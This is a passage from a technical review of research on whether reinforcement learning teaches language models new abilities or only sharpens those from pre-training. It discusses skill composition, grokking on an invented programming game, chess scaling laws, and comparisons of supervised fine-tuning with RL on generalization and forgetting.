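All of these conclusions depend on knowing that the test wasn't in the model's training data. Radford and colleagues checked GPT-2 by looking for eight-word sequences shared between its tests and its training text. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in common language-modelling tests also appeared in the web text, less than the 5.9% that appeared in those tests' own training sets. The overlap had little effect on scores. When the team removed every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

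The problem grew as models were trained on more text. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions before they trained GPT-3, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They concluded that the overlap had little effect on most tests, and they marked or dropped the results that looked doubtful. Searching for matching strings of words also misses reworded questions, and Ruis and colleagues cite work showing that these can affect scores too.

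There is stronger reason to suspect that more recent models saw test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, appears to have memorized problems from MATH-500. Even a contest held after a model's training cutoff may include problems very similar to ones in its training data, because people who write contest problems often adapt old ones.

Memorization is easiest to rule out when researchers generate the test problems themselves. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems from their test and found only 17, far too few to explain its score of 80.2%. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 could apply a procedure to new numbers. But the training text certainly contained many other sums, so the result isn't evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar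 kind of task.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a test of GPT-3 on puzzles in which it had to recover a distorted word. Without examples, GPT-3 scored below 10% on every version. With 100 examples in its context, it restored 67% of words that had stray punctuation between the letters, but under 1% of words written backwards. The researchers couldn't be certain that such puzzles were absent from the training text. Pre-training clearly gives large models some ability in a very wide range of subjects. But that ability differs sharply between tasks that look almost the same to a person, and few tests are new enough to show how much of it is transfer.

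## Whether RL adds abilities, and what pre-training must supply first

Invented tasks make memorization unlikely. They also allow a better test of whether RL adds abilities than Yue and colleagues could run on maths and programming, because researchers can choose which parts of the task a model learns before RL begins.

### Combining skills the model already has

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a skill as the ability to work out what a function does to a string of letters. In an invented example, f reverses a string, turning "abc" into "cba", and g doubles each letter, turning "abc" into "aabbcc". The researchers first used next-token training to teach a model such functions one at a time, then ran RL on problems that apply one function to the output of another, like g(f("abc")), which is "ccbbaa".

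After RL, the model could solve combinations of functions that weren't in its training data, including chains of more than two. The ability to combine skills also transferred to a different task, for which the model had been trained only on the individual skills.

In one control, the model was trained with RL on single functions only. It became very good at those but didn't learn to combine them. In the other, next-token training on the same data as the successful RL run reproduced none of that run's results. So the model needed both RL and problems that required combining functions, although the controls don't show which feature of RL made the difference.

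A supporter of the selection view could reply that the model already knew how to carry out one instruction after another, and that RL only got it to do so with new functions. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives this reply some support. Its problems are chains of calculations in an unusual number system, where each calculation uses the previous answer. RL on chains of three to five calculations helped a lot if SFT had included some two-calculation chains, but didn't help if SFT had covered only individual calculations. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with Yuan's result. Both results could be right if Yuan's model, an existing language model, had picked up some habit of chaining steps before the experiment.

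In *OMEGA* (2025), which used maths problems, RL on separate skills also did little to help models combine them. After RL, models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but almost always failed problems that needed both. Training had included no problems that needed both skills, so this matches Yuan's first control. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills, while practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

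Some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. The expression (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 splits the work into two equal halves, while 3 × (5 + (7 − 2)) = 30 nests each step inside the next, always on the right. During RL, models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on those nested on the right. One plausible reason is that a model writing from left to right must commit to "3 ×" before it has worked out the bracket. The models still generalized to more numbers than they had trained on and to unfamiliar expression shapes, so they had learned more than a fixed list of patterns.

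### Sudden success after long failure

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a task that their starting model failed completely. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots, into a small programming language. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and branch on that colour, or add a colour to the end. It must send each robot to the right exit. The game's original solutions survived only as images, and the team invented the syntax and all the puzzles, so a model couldn't have memorized the answers.

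In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt in a group failed.

The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. Progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Starting from a model warmed up this way, they switched to a pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the model solved the whole family. The team calls this "grokking", which means generalization that appears suddenly after a long period without visible progress.

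Each of those 450 steps used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or about 346,000 attempts in total. Even a success rate of 0.1% would have given RL about 350 correct programs to reinforce. Reinforcing these rare successes could have gradually made them common enough for training to speed up, so the jump doesn't require a sudden discovery.

The result still refutes a practical version of the selection view, that RL can't teach a model to solve problems it fails in 128 attempts. It doesn't refute the version in which the starting model gives a correct program some tiny probability, because sampling can't show that a success rate is zero. With no success in 12,800 attempts, the average rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. The model also started with useful knowledge, since it had already been through training stages after pre-training, and its prompt explained the rules of the language and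 gave an example program.

Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. After the team trained one copy of the model on easy puzzles and then on another type of pattern matching, RL led to near-complete mastery of the target family. A second copy practised puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a binary number, and its success rate on the target family stayed low. The intermediate practice had to share a method with the target as well as being of suitable difficulty. On a harder family of puzzles, the full success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit.

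Sun and colleagues tested transfer with a second task, in which the model writes a program to simulate a bouncing ball. They trained it on 6,000 basic problems covering six separate skills, such as handling gravity, a moving box or several balls. These were the results:

| Test problems | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, like the training problems | Mostly low | 70–85% |
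| Easy, one level above training | Rare | 50–75% |
| Medium | Rare | 15–50% |
| Hard | Rare | Under 10% |
| Two skills combined, such as a moving box with gravity | Near zero | 60–70% |
| New kinds of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near zero | Near zero |

The model's success on the combined problems is surprising, because training covered only single skills and both Yuan's control and *OMEGA* would lead us to expect failure. Sun's team suggests that code is easier to combine, since a program can often handle two effects by merging the parts that handle each, while a maths problem may need a new idea about how two methods fit together. If so, success at combining code may be weak evidence about other subjects. The last row matters most for the larger argument, because it shows that RL extended and merged what the model could do but produced almost nothing when a problem called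 for a different kind of solution.

### Practice just beyond the pre-trained range

The puzzle experiments used models whose pre-training only their developers could inspect. Zhang and colleagues controlled the pre-training too, training a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Before RL, given 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

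They then ran RL separately on four ranges of difficulty, with about 200,000 problems in each run:

| Operations in the RL problems | Position relative to pre-training | Reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Inside the range | Levelled off |
| 9–12 | Across the boundary | Rose clearly |
| 11–14 | Just beyond it | Rose clearly |
| 17–20 | Far beyond it | Levelled off |

On problems with up to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problem lengths it trained on. Training with RL at the edge of the model's competence (11 to 14 operations) consistently raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42%. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, longer than any in pre-training or that RL run. A solution counted as correct only if every required step and the answer were right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

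The flat pass@128 on the easier problems is weak evidence about whether RL adds abilities, because the base model already scored close to 100% and the score couldn't have risen much even if RL had taught the model something. The comparison among the harder problems is better evidence, because pass@128 could rise there, and whether it did depended on which problems were used for RL.

Based on these results, Zhang and colleagues propose that the two camps disagree because they tested tasks that pre-training covers to different degrees. Yue and colleagues tested maths and code, which pre-training covers well, and found that RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Yuan and Sun used tasks with little coverage and found that RL added new abilities. Yuan and colleagues likewise say that the earlier pass@k results hold only for tasks where the base model already does well.

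Zhang's account explains part of the disagreement but doesn't fully fit the contest results that Yue's team reported. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-weight base model failed 7 of 30 problems in every attempt, so there was room to improve, yet its RL-trained version solved fewer problems. Perhaps the training problems were too easy or too hard for the model. Zhang's account also predicts no change in pass@128 on well-covered problems, whereas Yue's team often found a decline. That decline needs a separate explanation, such as overtraining on problems the model could already solve.

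Zhang advises choosing RL problems at the edge of the model's competence and updating the selection as the model improves. A 15-operation problem that is too hard at first could become useful later in training. This requires a supply of problems graded by difficulty, which is easy to generate for arithmetic but much harder to create for, say, legal work.

Rewarding correct steps can also help. When Zhang's team combined the usual reward for the final answer with credit for each correct step, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4–5%. Sun's partial credit served a similar purpose, but in that case learning would not start without it.

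### How much exposure is enough

To find out what pre-training has to supply, Zhang's team varied how much of a second kind of story a model saw in pre-training. The pre-training text was mostly zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems were rare and had only two operations, enough to teach the vocabulary but not long calculations. RL then used 200,000 problems of all lengths, half about zoos and half about schools.

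RL failed to produce good results on school problems when they made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, raising pass@128 by up to 60%. Although 1% is a small share, it is still a fair amount of text, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of very simple problems.

Half of the RL problems were about schools, so these figures show when RL can learn from a new context, not whether its gains transfer to a context it never used. The researchers tested transfer in a second experiment, where they varied the share of school problems in RL and kept two-operation school problems at 1% of pre-training. With 0% or 1% school problems in RL, the model gained little on them. With 10%, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little more. Both stages therefore had to include some problems from the new context.

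The 1% threshold depends on what the examples contain. In another run, school problems made up only 0.1% of the pre-training data, but they covered the full range from 2 to 20 operations. RL on zoo problems alone then carried over substantially to school problems, so these examples evidently helped more than the same number of trivial ones.

When the model solved short school problems, it mostly reused patterns from its solutions to zoo problems. On long ones, its correct solutions more often had a different structure, especially if it had seen more school problems in pre-training. This counts against the idea that RL only led the model to copy stored solutions into a new story, although every step was still ordinary arithmetic.

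These results bear on when a developer should introduce reasoning data. Akter and colleagues (2025) argue for "front-loading" it, or putting structured reasoning examples into pre-training so that later stages can build on them. Zhang's team ran a small test of a related idea by varying the share of relatively hard problems in pre-training while keeping RL fixed at 11 to 14 operations. More hard problems in pre-training improved the model both before and after RL. But RL itself added the most when hard problems made up about a fifth of pre-training, raising pass@128 on the longest problems by more than 22 points, and it added less when they were more common.

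A developer who cares about the final model should follow the first result and front-load suitable data, if it exists. Measuring only the gain from RL could lead to the opposite conclusion, because a weaker starting model has more room to improve. Comparisons of how much RL helps two commercial models with different pre-training can mislead for the same reason.

Mid-training offers another place to add such data. Zhang's team compared it with RL at equal computing cost, which they converted into tokens with

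$$T_{\text{RL}} = \frac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L$$

N is the number of RL problems, r is the number of attempts at each, and L is the length of an attempt in tokens. The factor of 5/3 comes from the computation per token. RL takes about 10 units per weight for each token (2 to generate it, 2 to check it against a reference copy of the model and 6 to train on it), while mid-training takes 6. With six attempts of 2,048 tokens at each problem, RL on 102,400 problems takes as much computation as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

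The best split between mid-training and RL depended on the length of the problems. For problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending 80% on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1. For the longest problems, spending 20% on mid-training and 80% on RL was better. The team reports that combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the best pass@128 on those problems.

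Mid-training also had the advantage of showing the model complete written solutions, whereas RL supplied only problems and a score for each attempt. The comparison is useful to anyone who has good solutions to train on, but less relevant to a problem that nobody has solved.

### Predicting the results of RL from pre-training

Shen and colleagues measured the relation between the stages over a much wider range of budgets. They pre-trained chess models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. SFT then taught the models to write several possible continuations before choosing a move. During RL, a model received a reward of 1 if it found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise.

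Running RL from every pre-trained model would have cost too much, so the team used four sizes between 20 million and 680 million weights. Stopping pre-training at different points gave them 36 combinations of model size and pre-training length. They summarized the results in a joint scaling law:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}}, N, T) = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

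R is pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty, C_RL is the amount of compute used for RL, N is the number of weights, T is the number of pre-training tokens, and L_pt is the model's loss on human games it hadn't seen. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, fixed at 10²⁰ calculations. When C_RL equals C_ref, the first term alone gives the score. The second term is log-linear in RL compute, like the gains Amodei reported, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in that compute.

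The two functions have the forms

$$f(L) = a_0 + a_1 e^{-a_2 L}, \qquad g(N,T) = b_0 + b_1\log_{10}T + b_2\log_{10}N$$

With the team's fitted constants, f gives a score of about 14% at a pre-training loss of 0.55, 24% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.45. Small differences in how well a model predicts human games therefore go with large differences in how well it solves puzzles after the same amount of RL.

The function g describes how fast a model improves during RL. The researchers refitted it several times, leaving out a different model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pre-training tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many weights added only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

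Pre-training loss strongly predicts a model's score after RL, with lower loss going with higher scores. In absolute value, their rank correlation ranged from 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of RL compute to 0.99 at the largest, where 1 would mean that ranking the models from lowest to highest loss exactly matched ranking them from highest to lowest score. The correlation was already 0.92 before RL began, so much of the predictive power comes from better pre-trained models starting ahead and staying ahead.

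The law also predicted runs held out of the fit, with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. When the team held out all the runs of the largest model, the error rose to nearly 5 points, so the fitted numbers may be unreliable for models thousands of times larger.

Shen and colleagues could run RL on the smallest of the four models long enough to estimate where its performance would level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and versions with lower pre-training loss tended to have higher ceilings. More RL would not have made up for short pre-training in these runs. The selection view predicts this, but someone who thinks RL creates new skills could say that better pre-training gives a model more skills to combine.

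For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of the training budget to give RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The fitted law predicts a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million. Scores change very little near the best split, so the upward trend is better established than either percentage. With a small budget, extra pre-training helps more than extra RL because RL has too little to build on. As the budget grows, each further doubling of pre-training helps less, until extra RL helps more.

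These results are for pass@1. For all but the smallest model, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell during RL, and longer pre-training was often the better way to raise it. This seems to support Yue's team, but the choice of puzzles could also explain it. Shen's team drew 70% of its RL puzzles from the two easiest of five levels. If, as Zhang argues, RL needs problems at the edge of a model's competence to widen what it can solve, this mixture was poor for the larger models. Repeating the chess runs with puzzles matched to each model's ability would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

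### Three changes in how a model chooses moves

Chess makes it possible to look inside these averages, since every position has a short list of legal moves and the puzzle specifies the right one. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of each legal move before and after RL by sampling 128 pieces of reasoning per puzzle. They did this for one model with 50 million weights and described three main kinds of change:

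| Change during RL | How the team defined it | Where it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening known correct moves | The correct move was already among the model's top three and gained probability | Easy puzzles |
| Finding rare correct moves | The correct move had a probability under 5% and rose into the top three | Hard puzzles |
| Reinforcing wrong moves | The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability | Hard puzzles |

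One hard puzzle shows how the stages can differ. After pre-training, the model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves without favouring the correct one. During RL, the correct move became the model's first choice, but a different wrong move kept a substantial share.

The team also tested whether RL had only sharpened the earlier preferences. Uniform sharpening raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 2, for example, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. The order stays the same, so uniform sharpening cannot lift a lower-ranked move into the top three. After 750 steps of RL, the best-fitting power was 1.35, and it accounted for only about 17% of the total difference between the policies before and after RL.

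So RL did more than exaggerate the model's existing ranking. Whether it discovered anything is less clear, because "rare" here means less likely than 5%. A model that gives a move a 4% chance will choose it at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by the pass@k standard it could already find that move. The "rare" category ranges from moves like this, which the selection view can easily explain, to moves that were practically impossible.

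The wrong moves help explain why pass@16 stays flat. RL makes the correct move more likely on some hard puzzles and a wrong move more likely on others, so gains and losses can cancel out. The training reward shouldn't favour wrong moves directly, since they earn nothing. But the model uses the same weights for every puzzle, so a type of move that wins easy puzzles may become more likely in hard ones where it loses.

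RL also improved the moves the model considered in its written reasoning, mostly by widening the search, which got hardly any deeper. Even late in training, few attempts by the 50-million-weight model contained all the player's moves in a four-move solution. Sun's team found a similar limit with the bouncing balls, where gains shrank as the problems got harder.

### Larger models and ordinary maths

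Because chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and exact rules for judging a move, Shen's team also tested their law on language. They pre-trained a model with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a mathematical web collection. They took 14 versions from different points in the run, the earliest after 10 billion tokens, and trained each with the same SFT and then RL on about 25,000 maths problems. Versions with lower loss again did better after RL, and versions pre-trained on more tokens gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

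The check is encouraging, but all 14 versions come from a single run in which the loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so it can't separate the effect of loss from that of token count. It also used only one model size and reported only pass@1. The evidence for the findings about pass@16, the best division of a budget and the three kinds of change therefore still comes only from chess.

The experiments on combining skills have better support at larger scale. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems with checkable answers, so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. It compares RL on ordinary problems with RL that includes such pairs, then tests both on chains of three problems (average accuracy over eight attempts):

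| Weights in the model | RL on ordinary problems | RL including linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

As in Yuan's string experiment, training on pairs helped with longer chains, here in models with up to 30 billion weights. But the measure is close to pass@1, so these figures can't show whether the models were unable to solve the longer chains before RL or could solve them only unreliably. Linking two solved problems is also a simple kind of combination, closer to following given steps than to choosing the right theorem for a proof.

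*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* does report a gain on ordinary maths when the model gets repeated attempts. RL raised the pass@32 of a 7-billion-weight model, which SFT on puzzles had already improved, by a further 6 points on a set of hard olympiad problems. The same RL made the model less likely to propose hypotheses and backtrack. A bonus for correct solutions that differed from the model's usual ones restored some of this behaviour and added another 7 points. How much RL narrows a model's range thus seems to depend at least partly on the reward, which developers can change.

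These studies narrow the factual disagreement between the two camps. RL can make a model solve problems that it failed in all 128 attempts, which supports Amodei's view and contradicts the stronger versions of the selection view. RL has done this where the model already had most of the necessary parts and where training helped it make early progress, through partial credit, related practice or problems only slightly too hard. RL failed where the parts were missing, as with the school problems at 0% exposure, which is consistent with the selection view.

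Whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability depends on the definition. It is more useful to ask how far such combinations can go, but there is little evidence on this. The experiments that controlled pre-training used models with at most a billion weights, and those with larger models used string functions, game puzzles, linked problems or olympiad maths. In the one test that required a different kind of solution, Sun's repeating paths, a 4-billion-weight model still scored close to zero after 300 steps of RL. A much larger model trained for far longer might do better.

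## Whether the objective or the data decides how far training carries

In Yuan's string experiment, next-token training on the same data failed where RL succeeded, which suggests that the reward itself matters. But comparisons of pre-training with RL usually change both the objective and the data. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate an enormous variety of text, while RL rewards success on a few kinds of task. If one stage generalizes further than the other, either difference could be the reason.

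| | Narrow data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating given text | SFT on one kind of task | Pre-training |
| Earning reward | RL on one kind of task | RL on ordinary text, or in a great many environments |

Comparing pre-training with maths-only RL changes both the objective (the row) and the data (the column). Amodei claims that the data matters and the objective doesn't. To test this, researchers have to change one at a time, and none of the experiments below fills all four cells with the same model and the same amount of computation.

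The rows also differ in who writes the text, and much of the apparent effect of reward seems to come from this.

### Imitation and reward on the same narrow task

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two objectives on narrow data. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which handles images and text, some initial SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

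In one task, a card game, the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card once and equaled 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It answered with compass directions during training and had to use words like "left" and "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images, and the team also tested changes in what the images showed.

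| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, from black to red | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City, from New York to cities worldwide | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

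(For the direction words, the scores are the share of single steps that were right.)

RL outperformed SFT in every comparison, but the source of the gap varied. When the rules changed, most of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. In the text version of the navigation task, the two models ended up 90 points apart, and the drop in SFT's score accounts for nearly 80 of those points. When the city changed, most of the gap came from RL's improvement, as RL gained 61 points and SFT lost fewer than 6. Under the new card values, RL gained only 3 or 3.5 points and the model still failed about 85% of the time, so saying that it "generalizes" overstates the result.

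The gains also depended on the set-up, which let the model try each problem several times and gave it a message from an automatic checker after every try. RL improved the text card game under the new rule by about half a point when the model had only one try, compared with 6 points when it had ten. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on that game failed, because the model rambled and produced nothing the checker could score. RL also couldn't repair a model that had already been through too much SFT.

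*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's failures in tests like these largely to prompts that never vary. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore it and still fit the training data. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the answers, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's decision-making tasks. This doesn't explain why RL did better with unvarying prompts, but it shows that better data can prevent the collapse.

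### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer to new subjects. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 or so maths problems. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, with its long reasoning mode switched on for one copy and off for another, and the team kept only correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. Each figure below averages four tests:

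| Tests | Before | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

(The middle row is recalculated from the individual scores. The paper prints an average of 60.0 for RL, but its four scores average 51.0.)

In the last row, RL ended 32 points above SFT on long reasoning. About 25 of those points come from a fall in SFT's score, and only 7.5 from a rise in RL's. The gap alone therefore overstates how much maths training with RL taught the model about conversation and following instructions.

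The averages in the middle row also depend heavily on a single planning test, on which all three trained models rose from 10.7 to at least 65. That jump is so large that the base model may have been answering in the wrong format. Without that test, RL raises the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while SFT on long reasoning raises it only to 37.5. The difference is clearest in coding, where RL raised the score from 29.7 to 40.6 and SFT on long reasoning lowered it to 21.9.

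Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models, using a "transferability index":

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in maths}}$$

RL-trained models scored consistently higher on the index, but it is a poor measure, and the raw scores are better evidence. A relative gain is very large when a model starts with a low score, and dividing by the maths gain inflates the index for models that learned little maths. In the controlled experiment, SFT on short reasoning scored +742 on the index for other reasoning and RL scored +80, even though RL did better on three of the four tests.

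Some of the performance lost after SFT may reflect new habits rather than lost knowledge. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained on long reasoning filled its response with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Such an email fails an instruction-following test even if the model can still write a normal one.

### Why RL changes the model less

Huan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far training had moved each model from its starting point. RL moved the model much less than SFT on short reasoning did, even on maths, the subject of the RL training. On an instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT. On maths problems, it was 0.084 for RL and 0.372 for SFT.

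The proposed cause is that RL trains on the model's own outputs. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and the base model usually gets it wrong (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | A | B | Wrong answers | Divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| Correct attempts kept in proportion | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.20 |
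| Always B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

The last three policies are all perfectly accurate. RL tends towards the second row because it reweights answers the model already gives. SFT imitates the demonstrations, so if the teacher always writes B, the model has to move a long way and ends up no more accurate than the policy in the second row. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among policies that are always right, the one that keeps the model's correct answers in their original proportions diverges least from the original model. It also proves, under simplifying conditions, that the policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy the model can represent.

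They then linked this distance to forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by SFT and by RL on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of training settings, and retested it on unrelated benchmarks. At the same level of success on the new task, RL left scores on those benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply in maths. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

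Their "forgetting law" predicts the loss of old abilities from D, the average KL divergence on prompts from the new task alone. This is useful in practice because a developer can measure D without listing everything the model might forget. In a small image-recognition network, a curve based on D explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever objective the team had used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, D explained 71%. (D weights each answer by its probability before fine-tuning. The proofs and the table above use the version that weights it by its probability afterwards, which predicted forgetting almost as well in the small network, at 93%.)

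To separate the effect of using the model's own text from that of pushing down wrong answers, Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns only from right answers | Also pushes down wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Text from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |
| The model's own attempts | "1–0 Reinforce" | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row forgot little, much less than the two in the top row. 1–0 Reinforce amounts to sampling from the current model and running SFT on the correct attempts, so an SFT-like loss was enough to keep forgetting low when the text came from the model itself. In the small network, SFT on the closest possible set of correct labels forgot even less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

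Two other papers describe how a fixed set of answers could do harm. *TMS* (2026) points out that a model in training often finds another good way to phrase a solution. The reference answer then becomes unlikely, so its loss is high and the update pulls the model back towards the reference wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a very simple one-token model that fitting a teacher's style can disturb earlier predictions even if every demonstration is correct.

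Staying close to the base model explains why RL loses less, but a model that never changed would also learn nothing. Closeness therefore can't explain RL's larger gains, such as the 61-point improvement in unfamiliar cities or the better coding scores after maths practice. RL also doesn't always preserve abilities it doesn't train. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that RL in one agent environment lowered scores in others.

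### Imitation with better data

If the source of the training text is what matters, SFT on suitable text should generalize about as well as RL. Several papers test this prediction or build on it. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) keeps the ordinary SFT loss and uses sampling to bring answers from outside sources closer to what the model would write. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) instead proposes filtering the data used for SFT of models that handle images.

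*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forgot as it learned a series of tasks. With plain SFT, the measure of change on earlier tasks fell to −13.93. The researchers then had the latest version of the model answer a few old prompts and mixed the answers that earned a good reward into the next round of SFT. Replaying 10% of the old material improved the figure to −0.65, and replaying 1% improved it to −2.29. Reviewing old prompts would help regardless of who wrote the answers, so ordinary replay is a fairer baseline than plain SFT. Compared with ordinary replay, the method still cut forgetting by 46%.

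To measure gains on new subjects, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and evaluated it on twelve other reasoning tests. RL raised the average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did worse, whether the answers came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the RL-trained copy of the model itself. The copy's answers carried over better than Qwen3-14B's, and a 70/30 blend of the two was better than either alone.

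The team then noticed that RL had been getting far more material, since it made eight attempts at each problem. They enlarged the SFT dataset in steps:

| What SFT matched | Training examples | Result on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Clearly below RL |
| Correct attempts in RL | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All attempts in RL, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |
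| The same, with 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Above RL |

Imitating wrong solutions helped, which would be odd if models learned only from the final answer. Hou and colleagues suggest that failed attempts still contain many good steps. They also used a language model to identify 138 solution methods in the data. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often, and more often successfully, on other subjects. Part of RL's advantage may therefore have been variety, which gives some support to Amodei's view, even though all the training problems were maths.

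The result doesn't make RL unnecessary, because most of the best dataset came from a model that had already been through RL. SFT could copy what RL had found, but somebody had to run RL first. (Yuan's control seems to conflict even with that, and nobody has explained the difference.)

The averages also include failures that have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2% and the RL-trained model 45.7%. The model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it answered in a form that the grading program couldn't read. This test alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between the RL and SFT models' averages over the twelve tests.

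### Reward on ordinary text

The remaining cell of the table combines reward with broad data. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used ordinary documents as RL tasks. At a chosen position in a document, the model writes a short piece of reasoning before it predicts the next token. The reward is the improvement in the prediction:

$$r = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

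Here c_t is the reasoning, x_t is the true next token, and p̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the copy gives the true token a probability of 10% and the reasoning raises this to 20%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The model writes several pieces of reasoning at each position, and training compares them much as GRPO does. This method needs no answer key, so it can train on almost any text.

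The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on a billion tokens of academic papers, maths textbooks and web pages, rewarding one randomly chosen position per document. For comparison, they continued ordinary pre-training on the same tokens.

| Average score | Before | Continued pre-training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 24.4 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Science and general knowledge | 34.5 | 32.0 | 39.7 |
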